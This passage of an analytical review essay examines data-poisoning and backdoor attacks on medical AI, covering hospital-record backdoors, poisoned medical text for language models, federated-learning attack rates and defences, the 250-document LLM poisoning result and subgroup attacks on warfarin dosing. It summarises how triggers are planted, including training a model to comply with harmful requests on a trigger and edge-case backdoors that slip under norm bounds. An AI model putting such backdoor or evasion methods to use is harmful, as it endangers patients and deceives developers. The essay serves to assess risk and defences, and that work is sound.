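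These backdoors work only if someone also puts the trigger into a patient's data. *SoK* assumes a criminal who can alter both the training data and a patient's data, perhaps through a virus in the storage system. Anyone with that much access could change the patient's readings directly, without poisoning the model. The backdoor's advantage is that a small trigger may be harder to notice than plainly false readings.

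A backdoor planted through a few compromised devices could harm patients elsewhere only if the trigger appeared in their data without the attacker's help. An exact pattern of gaps across 816 cells is very unlikely to do so. A common feature, such as an age group or a particular medicine, would appear naturally, but genuine records would also contain it and counteract the false ones. The very low poisoning rates in these experiments are therefore weak evidence about attacks that need no access to the victim.

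### Medical text

Attackers can poison language models without a device or a place in a study, because these models learn partly from web pages that anyone can publish. Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, tested such an attack on The Pile, a public collection of training text. They replaced 0.001% of the text with false medical claims. In one test this took 2,000 invented articles about vaccines, and the model produced 4.8% more harmful content. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard medical benchmarks, so a developer relying on them would have missed the problem.

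Only a tiny share of the text was false, but the effect was also tiny compared with a backdoor that works 98% of the time. However, the false articles needed no trigger, because patients and doctors ask about vaccines anyway, and in that respect this attack is more worrying than the hospital backdoors.

*Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks* (Das, Tariq and colleagues, 2024) used poisoned breast-cancer notes to manipulate the output of BioGPT, a language model trained on biomedical literature. *BadCLM* (2024) applied backdoor attacks to language models that work with health records. An attacker would need some way into a hospital's records to do either, and clinical notes are harder to reach than web pages.

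False medical text could also distort the health summaries that a language model writes from SensorFM's predictions, even if every sensor reading were genuine.

### The broadest warning

*Cybersecurity of AI medical devices* (Biasin, Kamenjašević and Ludvigsen, 2022) treats poisoning as a threat to medical AI as a whole and calls it the biggest known threat to systems based on machine learning.

Abtahi makes the fullest case for concern, drawing on 41 studies published between 2019 and 2025. According to the paper, 100 to 500 false samples are enough to poison a model, typically with a success rate of at least 60%.

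The evidence behind these figures is mostly not medical. It covers six kinds of system:

- Three are language models, which the studies attacked with standard language datasets, synthetic feedback or simulated federated training.
- Two are image models, which the studies tested mainly on general image collections, with some medical images.
- One is reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards which action to take. A system that learned treatment in this way could harm patients directly if someone poisoned it, but these results come from simulated environments with no patients.

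The success rates are all for backdoor attacks, and each is the share of inputs containing a trigger for which the model gives the attacker's intended result. They are not evidence that 500 false records could shift a dosing formula for all patients, as the warfarin attacks did. None of the six entries concerns glucose forecasts, heart recordings or other sensor data.

Some of the sourcing is also weak. The entry for vision transformers, a type of image model that became established in 2020, directly cites only a 2018 paper, though the table refers readers to a supplement for more. The main reference list contains none of the poisoning experiments on health data described above. They would have given the review more relevant evidence, including the ECG result in which an attack with 1% false recordings failed.

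Abtahi then applies the evidence to eight hypothetical attacks and rates the confidence in each. "High" would mean direct support from relevant health-care experiments, "medium" means support from similar studies in other fields, and "low" means extrapolation with significant uncertainty.

| Hypothetical attack | Estimated time to detection | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| An X-ray model misses pneumonia in one demographic group | 6–12 months | Medium |
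| A clinical language model favours certain medicines | 6–12 months | Medium |
| Scheduling software favours certain surgeons or clinics | 3–6 months | Medium |
| One hospital corrupts a shared model for rare cancers | Over 1 year | Medium |
| Fake patients put scripted histories into health records | Over 1 year, or never | Low |
| Altered records bias the allocation of donor organs | 3–5 years | Low |
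| Altered records bias intensive-care triage in a crisis | Over 1 year | Low |
| A vendor's poisoned model reaches 50–200 institutions | Over 1 year | Medium |

The paper gives no attack a "high" rating, which on its scale would mean direct support from health-care experiments. Most of the imagined attackers are insiders, such as a radiology technician with routine access to the image archive. Outsiders appear in the fake-patient attack, where they visit clinics instead of sending false readings from home, and in the vendor attack, where the attacker could be a foreign state or a competitor. The paper lists wearables as a place where false data could enter, but none of its eight scenarios starts with one.

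Insiders are still a reasonable worry. A technician who adds images to an archive every day doesn't need to break into anything, and 250 false images among a million would be hard to find by eye. The paper identifies where such a person could act and who might notice. It also proposes comparing several models' answers to find a poisoned one, but nobody has tested this in a clinic.

Abtahi states that the detection times are expert judgement, and they vary within the paper. The estimate is commonly 6 to 12 months in the summary, 6 to 24 months in a later passage, and often 12 to 24 months or more in the conclusion. The paper cites no case of a poisoned clinical model from which detection time could be measured.

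Its closest real case is a kidney function formula whose adjustment for race delayed Black patients' access to transplant evaluation for decades, until the adjustment was removed in 2022. This is good evidence that a systematic error can harm patients for years. But the adjustment was published openly as part of the formula, so the delay in removing it is better evidence of how slowly medicine corrects a known problem than of how long a hidden one would go unnoticed.

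## The case that real deployments are harder to poison

In the experiments described so far, the researchers chose how much false data to add, often 10% or 20%. Sceptics think few real attackers could get close to these rates. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) makes this argument in detail for federated learning. It notes that leading attack papers assume control of up to 25% of contributors. Google's phone keyboard, Gboard, learns to predict the next word through federated learning and has about a billion installations, so an attacker would have to control about 250 million phones to reach 25%.

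Shejwalkar and colleagues estimate that an attacker could realistically control at most 0.1% of contributors for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning. The second limit is lower because the attacker must break into each device to manipulate its updates, whereas data poisoning only requires feeding the device false data. Both limits come from earlier surveys and discussions with experts, not from measurements of real attacks. Some attack researchers dispute these limits. *XFED* (2026) accepts that poisoning a real federated system usually takes about 20% of contributors, but argues that malware could compromise that many.

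### Accuracy with few attackers

Shejwalkar and colleagues tested their limits on three datasets, none of them medical: handwritten characters divided among 34,000 simulated contributors, photographs among 1,000, and shopping histories among 5,000. The attacks were untargeted, and the server combined updates by plain averaging. The table shows the accuracy of the resulting models.

| Dataset | No attack | 0.1% of contributors send false data | 0.01% send manipulated updates |
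|---|---|---|---|
| Handwriting (FEMNIST) | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| Photographs (CIFAR10) | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Shopping (Purchase) | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

False data lowered accuracy by at most 2 percentage points. These results contradict earlier papers' claim that a single dishonest contributor could stop a plainly averaged model from learning at all. But the manipulated updates lowered accuracy by 10 points on handwriting and 9 on shopping, which is a lot for a system the paper calls highly robust. A later passage instead reports handwriting losses of about 5 points from false data and 2 from manipulated updates.

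The team's way of measuring accuracy may also make the models look more robust than they are, because the figure for each attack is the best accuracy the model reached in any round. With plain averaging, the attacker can multiply an update by as much as $10^{20}$, which ruins the model the first time the server uses that update. The 73.4% is therefore probably the accuracy the model had reached before that happened. The failure would be obvious, but a developer could restore the earlier model only if they had saved a copy of it.

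The sceptics' case depends partly on false data being much weaker than manipulated updates. *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier, 2024) challenged this with false images designed to imitate the effect of a manipulated update. When 1% of the images were false, an image classifier's accuracy fell to that of random guessing. But the attacker in this study knows the model's parameters at every training step and makes new false images each time. A volunteer who uploads glucose readings could not do that. An attacker who had broken into a device used in federated learning might see the parameters, but could then send a manipulated update directly, without needing false images.

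### How often an attacker takes part

In large federated systems, the server draws a small random group of contributors for each round. Shejwalkar and colleagues credit this sampling for much of the robustness they found. In their handwriting experiment, the server drew 50 of the 34,000 contributors per round for 500 rounds. If 0.1% of contributors are compromised, the chance that a round includes at least one of them is about

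$$1-(1-0.001)^{50}\approx 4.9\%.$$

About 24 of the 500 rounds would include an attacker, compared with only two or three at 0.01%.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, use a smaller example to criticise attacks that assume several attackers in every round. There are 100 contributors, and the server draws 10 of them each time. How many must an attacker control to have a 99% chance of getting at least four into a round? If a share $p$ is compromised and each draw is independent, the chance is

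$$1-\sum_{j=0}^{3}\binom{10}{j}p^{j}(1-p)^{10-j}.$$

The sum adds the chances of getting zero, one, two or three attackers. The result is 98.9% for $p=0.70$ and 99.1% for $p=0.71$, so the attacker needs 71 of the 100 contributors. A real server would not draw the same contributor twice in one round, which lowers the number to 69, but that is still very high.

But few attackers would need four places in nearly every round. The same calculation, without repeated draws, shows that getting one place is much easier.

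| Compromised contributors out of 100 | Rounds with at least one attacker | Rounds with at least four |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0% |
| 5 | 42% | 0.03% |
| 10 | 67% | 0.8% |
| 69 | Almost 100% | 99.1% |

Chen and colleagues also calculate a 0.001% chance of an attack lasting five rounds. This is the chance that the server draws one particular contributor in five given consecutive rounds. If ten contributors are compromised, the chance that each of those rounds includes at least one of them is about 13%.

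An attacker's irregular participation may not in itself weaken an attack much. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) compared backdoor attacks in which an attacker appeared at fixed intervals with attacks in which the server drew contributors at random. With the same average number of attacker appearances, the two behaved similarly, and the fixed schedule was only slightly more effective. Both worked less well when attackers made up under 1% of contributors.

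In *Attack of the Tails*, Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) found that attackers who took part in training less often needed longer to implant a backdoor, but still succeeded if training ran long enough. A health model that keeps learning from its users for years could give an attacker that time.

### Two cheap limits

Shejwalkar and colleagues recommend simple protections, including a cap on how much data each contributor can use. The strongest false-data attacks they tested gave each attacker at least 20,000 false records, while an honest contributor to the handwriting dataset held about 20.

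The cap matters because the usual average gives more weight to contributors with more data. Suppose the server draws 49 honest contributors with 20 records each and one attacker with 20,000. The attacker's update gets

$$\frac{20{,}000}{20{,}000+49\times 20}\approx 95\%$$

of the weight. With a cap of 20 records per contributor, it gets 2%. Shejwalkar and colleagues found a cap highly effective against untargeted data poisoning, although with plain averaging the benefit varied between datasets.

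A typical glucose sensor produces 288 readings a day, so nobody can plausibly submit thousands for a single day. An attacker could still claim to have worn a sensor for years. A developer could limit the number of days used per person, but this would also discard genuine data from long-term users.

A cap does not stop a Sybil attack, in which one attacker pretends to be many independent contributors. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that operators already prevent such attacks, so their results do not show what happens when that protection fails.

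The other protection, norm bounding, limits the size of each update. An update's norm is its overall size, which the server finds by squaring the change to each parameter, adding up the squares and taking the square root. If the norm exceeds a threshold $\tau$, the server shrinks the whole update to fit:

$$\Delta_k' = \Delta_k\cdot\min\left(1,\ \frac{\tau}{\lVert\Delta_k\rVert_2}\right).$$

For example, an update that changes one parameter by 3 and another by 4 has a norm of $\sqrt{9+16}=5$. If the threshold is 2, the server multiplies both changes by 2/5, which leaves 1.2 and 1.6. The update still points in the same direction, but its norm is now 2.

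In the earlier example, one contributor's −19 outweighed nine changes of +1. A threshold of 2 turns the −19 into −2 and makes the average +0.7, so the attacker can slow the model's progress but no longer reverse it.

With norm bounding, none of the attacks that Shejwalkar and colleagues tried within their limits lowered accuracy by more than 1 point on any of the three datasets. More elaborate aggregation rules did no better at these rates. In a longer test of 5,000 rounds, with 0.1% of contributors sending manipulated updates, accuracy fell by less than 5 points.

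Choosing the threshold is difficult. In one of Sun and colleagues' experiments, 90% of honest updates had norms below 2 in most rounds. A threshold of 3 stopped the backdoor with almost no effect on ordinary accuracy, but a threshold of 5 did not stop it. *FTA* (2023) reports that norm bounding weakened earlier backdoor attacks on three image datasets but failed on handwriting, where honest updates were larger. At round 10, honest updates had a norm of 1.2 for handwriting and 0.3 for pictures of clothing.

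Patients' updates may also vary widely, because people with the same disease can have very different glucose patterns. A threshold loose enough to keep unusual patients' updates intact would also let larger malicious updates through intact. These studies did not test norm bounding on health data, so it is unknown how much this would help attackers.

Secure aggregation also makes the limit harder to enforce, because the server cannot see individual updates to measure them. Contributors would have to prove cryptographically that their updates are within the limit. In 2019, Sun and colleagues described making such proofs efficient as an active area of research.

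Simple limits also help only if operators use them. Chen and colleagues examined 14 federated learning platforms and found that all offered plain averaging and 11 listed no defence against poisoning. Some of the 14 are only simulators, but six of the eight meant for real deployments listed no defence.

This may understate the available protection. Twelve of the 14 platforms support differential privacy, which hides any one contributor's influence on the model. In federated learning, differential privacy usually limits the norm of each update and then adds random noise, so an operator who turns it on for privacy may also get norm bounding. Operators can also add their own limits.

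### Backdoors that affect rare cases

Shejwalkar and colleagues studied only untargeted poisoning. They acknowledge in their appendix that simple label flipping can insert a backdoor into a federated model even with leading defences in place. Such a backdoor would hardly show in their accuracy figures.

Wang and colleagues designed edge-case backdoors, which take advantage of this. These backdoors affect inputs that occur naturally but rarely. In one experiment, the attackers labelled photographs of Southwest Airlines planes as trucks. The training data contained no other pictures of these planes, so the honest contributors' data did not correct the error. The attacks worked with 0.5% to 1% of contributors compromised.

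Norm bounding did not stop the strongest version of the attack. While training a local copy of the model on the false examples, the attacker repeatedly pulls the copy's parameters back to within the permitted distance of the server's model. Each update is small enough to pass unchanged, and the changes add up over many rounds.

The attack weakened when honest contributors also held correctly labelled pictures of the same planes. It was still fairly strong when they held half of the pictures, but weaker when they held 90%.

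Unlike the hospital backdoors described earlier, this kind of attack doesn't require anyone to put a trigger into the victim's record. The medical equivalent of a Southwest plane might be a patient with an unusual combination of conditions, whose genuine data would set off the fault. Wang and colleagues tested only images and text, but Chen and colleagues later tried the attack on hospital records.

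### Attacks under less tidy conditions

Attack research often leaves out the complications of real federated systems. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 attacks and 17 defences, but every simulated contributor took part in every round, and the only data were handwritten digits and small photographs. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) says that studies use such different datasets and attack settings that their relevance to real systems is hard to verify.

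Chen and colleagues tried to make the tests more realistic. They simulated 100 contributors, drew 10 per round, and let attackers control between 1 and 10 of the 100. The server used plain averaging with no poisoning defence. In the realistic condition, contributors held different mixtures of data, slower devices did less training, and some lost their connection before sending an update. In the idealised condition, all devices worked equally well and the data were evenly mixed, except in the handwriting dataset, which kept its original division by writer.

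The six datasets covered photographs, handwriting, news articles, film reviews, shopping histories and hospital discharge records. The team averaged each backdoor's success over the last tenth of the training rounds, so that one lucky round at the end would not count as a successful attack.

Several backdoors succeeded almost every time under idealised conditions, but results under realistic conditions depended heavily on the attack and the dataset, and success often fluctuated from round to round. Adding attackers did not reliably make attacks more successful. On the shopping data, one attack reached a high success rate with a particular number of attackers, but the model's ordinary accuracy also collapsed, which an operator would probably notice. Several attacks still worked well on photographs, news articles and film reviews.

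The hospital data came from Texas100, a set of 67,330 discharge records that models sort into 100 categories based on common medical procedures. Three of the four attacks tested on it succeeded much less often under realistic conditions. The fourth, the edge-case backdoor, remained consistently effective with little loss of ordinary accuracy. It is hard to detect and needs no trigger added to a victim's record. Texas100 is the only health dataset in the experiments described in this section, and the results give some support to both positions.

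The experiment has several weaknesses:

- One of the three failed attacks normally works by enlarging its update. Chen and colleagues ruled out such enlargement as unrealistic, so it isn't surprising that this attack did badly.
- The team changed the data, devices and connections together, so the results do not show which change weakened the attacks. They also cannot show how much random participation contributed.
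- The paper omits settings such as the exact trigger and target label, so it is unclear what counted as an edge case in hospital records.
- It reports results only for backdoors and leaves out those for untargeted attacks as incomplete.

Some attack researchers now design attacks under several of the conditions sceptics raise. *FedPoisonTTP* (2025) assumes an attacker who controls a single contributor, can take part only when the server happens to select that contributor, and must keep its updates within norm bounds.

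### From a billion phones to a few hundred patients

In a study of 1,000 patients, the 0.1% limit is one person. It sounds strict because the sceptics apply it to very large systems. The table shows what the two limits would mean for Gboard and for the health datasets described earlier.

| Training data | People or devices | 0.1% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gboard | About 1 billion | 1 million | 100,000 |
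| SensorFM, first stage | 5 million | 5,000 | 500 |
| GluFormer | 10,812 | 11 | 1 |
| Apple's labelled blood-pressure set | 3,216 | 3 | Less than 1 |
| MetaboNet | 3,135 | 3 | Less than 1 |
| Johns Hopkins glucose model | 592 | Less than 1 | Less than 1 |

The argument about scale is convincing for Gboard and fairly convincing for SensorFM's first stage, where an attacker would need thousands of watches to reach 0.1% of the total. It is much weaker for the glucose models, because one dishonest participant would make up 0.17% of the Johns Hopkins dataset. Small studies may instead be protected by screening participants more carefully than a phone app does.

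The results for federated learning also apply only partly to these health models, because their developers pooled the records in one place. In pooled training, the developer normally uses every record many times, whereas in federated learning a false record is used only in rounds when the server selects its contributor. Contributors to a pooled dataset also send records rather than model updates, so a server cannot limit the norms of their updates, but a cap on data per person would still work.

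Federated learning among hospitals typically involves at most 100 members, all of which take part in every round. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider model poisoning unlikely there because contracts bind the members and professionals maintain their software. They also simulated institutions training on data from many individual users, a small share of whom supplied false data. The attacks had a negligible effect even with plain averaging, whether the dishonest users were spread evenly or concentrated in a few institutions.

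Contracts and well-maintained software protect well against outsiders, but less well against the insiders in Abtahi's scenarios, who already have permission to change records. If one of 50 hospitals supplied false data, it would make up 2% of contributors, 20 times the sceptics' limit for data poisoning. If the hospitals held equal amounts of data and all of that hospital's records were false, 2% of all records would be false, the same share that damaged the warfarin models in Müller and colleagues' test.

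## Whether the number or the share of false records decides

Adding honest records may protect a model against some kinds of poisoning but not others. The sceptics assume that honest records dilute false ones, so a fixed number of false records does less harm as the dataset grows. This holds when the honest records bear on the prediction the attacker wants to change, but in a backdoor attack they may not. In the largest experiment on this question, 250 poisoned documents corrupted language models regardless of how much clean text accompanied them.

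### Averages and backdoors

Suppose 1,000 patients take an average of 30 mg of warfarin a week, and a model predicts that average for everyone. Ten false records of 100 mg change the prediction to

$$\frac{1{,}000\times 30+10\times 100}{1{,}010}\approx 30.7\text{ mg}.$$

Among 10,000 genuine patients, the same ten false records would raise the average dose by only 0.07 mg, and the attacker would need 100 of them to raise it by 0.7 mg. If doses have an upper limit, false records can't shift the average by more than their share of the data multiplied by the range of possible doses. A regression with bounded inputs and outputs behaves similarly.

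Now let the model add an amount $w$ to the dose whenever a record contains a trigger that no genuine record has. The genuine records keep the ordinary prediction $b$ close to 30 mg, but they contain no information about $w$. Only the $p$ false records, each with dose $v$, and the penalty on large weights determine it. If training minimises the sum of the squared errors plus $\kappa w^2$, the result is

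$$w=\frac{p}{p+\kappa}\,(v-b).$$

With ten false records of 100 mg and $\kappa=10$, the trigger adds about 35 mg, so a patient whose record contains it gets a prediction of about 65 mg. The formula does not include the number of genuine patients, so the prediction is about the same with 1,000 genuine patients as with a million.

A larger dataset can still dilute the false records if the penalty grows with it. The warfarin models in the 2018 experiments minimised the average error plus a penalty, which is equivalent to letting $\kappa$ grow with the dataset. If $\kappa$ is 10 for 1,000 patients, it is about 10,000 for a million, and the trigger adds only 0.07 mg. Developers usually choose a weaker penalty when they have more data, which would reduce this protection.

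### The 250-document result

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They usually used about 20 tokens (word fragments) of text per parameter, so larger models got more text. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training text, each containing some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. A successfully poisoned model would write nonsense after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

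The attack failed with 100 documents and worked with 250 and 500 at every model size. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest. The attack was no weaker on the largest model, even though the documents' share was about 22 times smaller.

The team found much the same in fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. They trained Llama 3.1, an 8-billion-parameter language model, to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. The formula they fitted to the results implies that an 80% success rate requires about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. They caution that other formulas could fit equally well.

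The threshold also depends on how the developer trains the model. When researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German after a trigger, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90 as they reduced the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters.

Continued training on clean text after the poisoned text slowly reduced the success of a language-switching backdoor. In fine-tuning, when all the poisoned examples came first, the backdoor's success rate fell close to zero after about 100,000 clean examples. A medical model might therefore lose a backdoor over time if its developer keeps updating it with new, clean readings. If the developer retrains it from scratch on the whole archive, the model learns from the false records again each time.

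Souly and colleagues did not test medical models or models that learn from sensor readings. The fault they trained in, nonsense after a rare phrase, is also much simpler than a plausible but wrong insulin dose. The experiment supports Abtahi's claim that a few hundred false samples can be enough whatever the size of the dataset, but only for this kind of backdoor. The lower end of Abtahi's range, 100 samples, was not enough.

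### Attempts to extend the result

Other experiments also show that the number of poisoned examples can matter more than their share, but the number needed differs between experiments. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs meant to plant hidden actions in a language model that can operate software tools. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when they made up nearly half of the data. Success became common at about 1,000. Near that boundary, the outcome depended on the random seed, which sets chance elements of training such as the order of the examples.

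More complicated triggers need more examples. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026), the trigger was a set of phrases that had to appear together. With nine phrases, some runs failed even with 10,000 examples, and with ten phrases most did. So a developer can't assume that an attack with fewer than 250 examples will fail or that one with more will succeed.

One result contradicts the count rule. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) gave language models a general liking for a chosen subject, without a trigger, and found that success depended on the share of poisoned examples. An attack with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as one with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean. A reader's comment on the team's post *phantom transfer and the basic science of data poisoning* suggests that this is because every clean example counteracts a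 broad change in behaviour, whereas clean examples without the trigger do little to counteract a backdoor. This matches the arithmetic for warfarin.

Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, offer a theory of why diluting poisoned records with clean ones protects neural networks so little. They compare a linear model with a simple network that can learn a feature for detecting the trigger. As the poisoned share $\pi$ falls, the attacker needs a stronger trigger, meaning one that is larger and easier to see. The required strength grows as $\pi^{-1/2}$ for the linear model but only as $\pi^{-1/4}$ for the network. If the share falls by a factor of 22, the trigger must become about 4.7 times stronger for the linear model and 2.2 times stronger for the network.

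The trigger in the 250-document experiment did not get stronger, so the theory explains why dilution is weak in neural networks, but not why it was absent in that experiment. Tests of the theory also used only shares of 1% and above, hundreds to thousands of times higher than those in the language models. If the theory holds for medical data, a linear dosing equation should be harder to backdoor with a small trigger than a neural network that forecasts glucose. A large trigger can still work on a linear model, as the pattern of gaps in hospital records did.

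### When clean data strengthen a backdoor

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found cases in which adding clean data made a backdoor stronger. In their simplest experiment, they took a small neural network that reads handwritten digits and trained it further on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in the corner and the false label "7", along with correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. Adding the patch to new images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 then made the network read 9.8% of them as 7. When they added 9,000 clean images of 0 to 4 to the training data, the figure rose to 60.5%.

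In the first training set, every image of a 0 to 4 had both the patch and the false label, so the network could link the label to the shape of the digit instead of the patch. Clean images of these digits ruled this out, which left only the patch to predict the false label. More images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 did not help the attack, because they did not separate the patch from the shapes of 0 to 4. The patch almost always worked on 0 to 4 with or without the clean images, so in this experiment the clean data extended an existing backdoor to other digits.

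The effect was stronger in a language model. A copy of the model, instructed to answer in German, wrote 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to a user called Michael. Fine-tuning the model on these poisoned lists alone had no visible effect. With 100,000 clean lists added, the model answered Michael in German 72% of the time, and other users in English.

Clarke and colleagues describe the pattern with a simple regression model. The strength of the backdoor, on a scale from 0 to 1, is

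$$L=\frac{1}{1+\dfrac{c}{n_p}+\dfrac{c}{a+q\,n_c}}.$$

Here $n_p$ is the number of poisoned examples, $n_c$ is the number of clean ones, and $q$ measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones apart from the trigger. The constants $a$ and $c$ are the penalties for attributing the fault to the task and to the trigger. The number of poisoned examples limits how strong the backdoor can get, and adding similar clean data brings it closer to that limit. With the team's illustrative values of $a=50$ and $c=1{,}500$, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give a strength of 0.03, and unlimited clean data of the same kind raise it to 0.77. With only 50 poisoned examples, the strength never exceeds about 0.03, however much clean data the developer adds.

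In practice, extreme dilution did eventually help, which the formula doesn't account for. Training processes examples in small batches, and once the average batch contained less than one poisoned example, adding clean data weakened the backdoor again.

A pooled glucose dataset would normally meet the condition for this effect, since most of its records are genuine and of the same kind as the false ones. A developer who tested a suspicious batch by training a model on it alone might find nothing wrong and then add it to the main dataset, where it would do harm. Nobody has tried this with patient data.

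### The share within a subgroup

An attacker doesn't need an artificial trigger if the model already treats some patients differently. Suppose a dataset of 1,000 records includes 20 genuine patients with a rare genotype who need 15 mg of warfarin a week. Ten of the other records are false, and claim that people with this genotype need 60 mg. The average for the group becomes

$$\frac{20\times 15+10\times 60}{30}=30\text{ mg}.$$

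The false records make up 1% of the dataset but a third of the records for patients with the genotype, and they double that group's average dose. If the other patients average about 30 mg, the average for the whole dataset rises by only 0.3 mg. A linear model with a separate column for the genotype can learn this error, because the weight on that column depends mainly on that group's records.

A backdoor is the extreme case of the same problem. No genuine patient has the trigger, so false records make up 100% of the group that does, however large the dataset is. The attacker still needs a minimum number of them to overcome the penalty or influence enough training steps.

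Groups this small exist in real warfarin data. *Comparison of Nine Statistical Model Based Warfarin Pharmacogenetic Dosing Algorithms* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2015) used 4,798 patients from the same international consortium that supplied the data for the poisoning experiments. Only 12 had two copies of CYP2C9\*3, a gene variant that slows the breakdown of warfarin. Six false patients added to those 12 would make up a third of the group and about 0.12% of the dataset, close to the sceptics' limit of 0.1% of contributors.

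An error in this group could be serious. *Warfarin Dosing in a Patient with CYP2C9∗3∗3 and VKORC1-1639 AA Genotypes* (Johnson, Richard and colleagues, 2014) describes a 74-year-old woman with two copies of this variant and a second variant that also lowers the required dose. On 2 mg a day, a low dose for most people, she had three significant bleeds in less than two weeks. Her doctors eventually stabilised her on 0.5 mg a day.

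Testing might miss such an error because dosing models are already inaccurate for patients who need little warfarin. Liu and colleagues compared nine kinds of model. The best was within 20% of the right dose for only 24% of low-dose patients, while all nine were that accurate for at least 55% of patients on intermediate doses.

Developers can reduce the risk by pulling predictions for small groups towards the overall average, but this makes predictions less accurate for groups that differ from that average. In the example with 20 genuine patients, suppose this adjustment has the same effect as adding 20 records of 30 mg. The clean model then predicts 22.5 mg for the group, and the poisoned one predicts 30 mg. The attack now adds 7.5 mg instead of 15 mg, but patients get 7.5 mg too much even without an attack.

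Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020), in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested attacks on subgroups and measured the number of false records relative to the size of the targeted group. With 126 false images in a training set of about 25,000, they raised the error rate in one group of photographs to 74%, while accuracy on other images stayed similar. Of their datasets, the closest to patient records was a table of census data, which a small neural network used to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. The groups in that table, defined by education, race and gender, had between 10 and 100 members.

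When the team added one false record for every two genuine ones in a group, the same ratio as in the warfarin example, the error rate rose by 31 percentage points in the worst-affected group and by 10 points for the ten worst-affected groups. The rise was presumably smaller in a typical group, so an attacker targeting a particular group could not count on a 31-point rise.

Theory also suggests judging vulnerability separately for each kind of patient. In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) conjecture that if the most data-efficient method needs $n$ clean records to learn to make a particular prediction correctly, a dataset of $N$ records can tolerate at most about $N/n$ false ones for that prediction, up to a constant factor. They prove this for several simple tasks. If learning the right answer for a common kind of patient takes 100 records, a dataset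 of 10,000 can tolerate on the order of 100 false records. If a rare kind of patient requires 1,000 records, because so few of them will be relevant, the same dataset can tolerate only about 10.

This limit grows with the dataset, but it is consistent with the 250-document result because the conjecture describes the best possible defence, while the language models had none. One defence splits the data into many parts, trains a separate model on each and takes a majority vote. With 1,000 parts, 250 false records can corrupt at most 250 votes. But each model learns from only a thousandth of the data, which would be far too little in a glucose study of 592 people.

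It is harder for an attacker to harm all patients than to harm one kind of patient. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) points out that false records that spoil one prediction may not affect another, so a single set of them may not spoil every prediction.

### Which rule fits which treatment model

The table applies these results to models like those described earlier. The last column is an inference from the mathematics and from experiments on other data.

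| Model and attacker's aim | Genuine records that counteract the attack | What probably decides |
|---|---|---|
| Warfarin equation, wrong for everyone | All | Share of the dataset |
| Warfarin equation, wrong for a rare genotype | Those of patients with the genotype | Share within that group |
| Glucose forecast, too high for everyone | All | Share of the dataset |
| Glucose forecast, wrong in a rare natural situation | Those from similar situations | Share within those records |
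| Heart-rhythm classifier with an artificial trigger | Few or none | Number, above some minimum |
| Language model that writes health summaries, with a trigger phrase | Few or none | Number, above some minimum |

Existing medical experiments can't confirm the lower rows. In the heart-rhythm experiment, the dataset stayed the same size, so the number and the share of poisoned recordings rose together. Either could explain why the backdoor worked at 5% but not at 1%.

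Personalisation makes the share of false records within a subgroup more important, because the more closely a model tailors its predictions, the fewer genuine patients support each one. A glucose model that learns how one uncommon insulin acts during exercise may depend on a few people, even if its training set contains thousands. Fine-tuning the model on one patient's own clean readings might correct a broad error in the base model, but would be less likely to correct an error about a situation the patient has not yet experienced.

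For sensor data, it is unclear what would count as one poisoned document. The 250 poisoned documents were separate texts, but a glucose monitor takes 250 readings in about 21 hours, and the training examples built from them overlap almost completely. One person could supply enough examples in a day if each counted separately, but the attacker would need 250 people if all of one person's examples counted as one.

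### An experiment on device data

Researchers could distinguish between these explanations using a public glucose dataset and a research model. They would independently vary the numbers of genuine and simulated false contributors, and include the same number of days of data from each contributor. The table shows the resulting share of false contributors.

| False contributors | 100 genuine | 300 genuine | 900 genuine |
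|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.9% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| 9 | 8.3% | 2.9% | 1.0% |
| 27 | 21.3% | 8.3% | 2.9% |

The damage should stay the same across each row if it depends on the number of false records, and across the three cells marked 2.9% if it depends on their share. The team would run the whole grid separately for a general shift in predictions, an error in a small natural group and an artificial trigger, since the answer probably differs between them. A second version would spread the same number of false readings over more people, to test whether the damage depends on the number of readings or the number of people.

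Training on a larger dataset usually takes more steps, so the team would need to repeat some runs with the number of steps held constant. They would also need several random seeds for each cell, because chance affected the results so much near the threshold in *SilentCall*. The most useful measurement would be the error in mg/dL for real people whose data was not used in training, reported separately for the group under attack.

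## Who could supply false patient data, and at what cost

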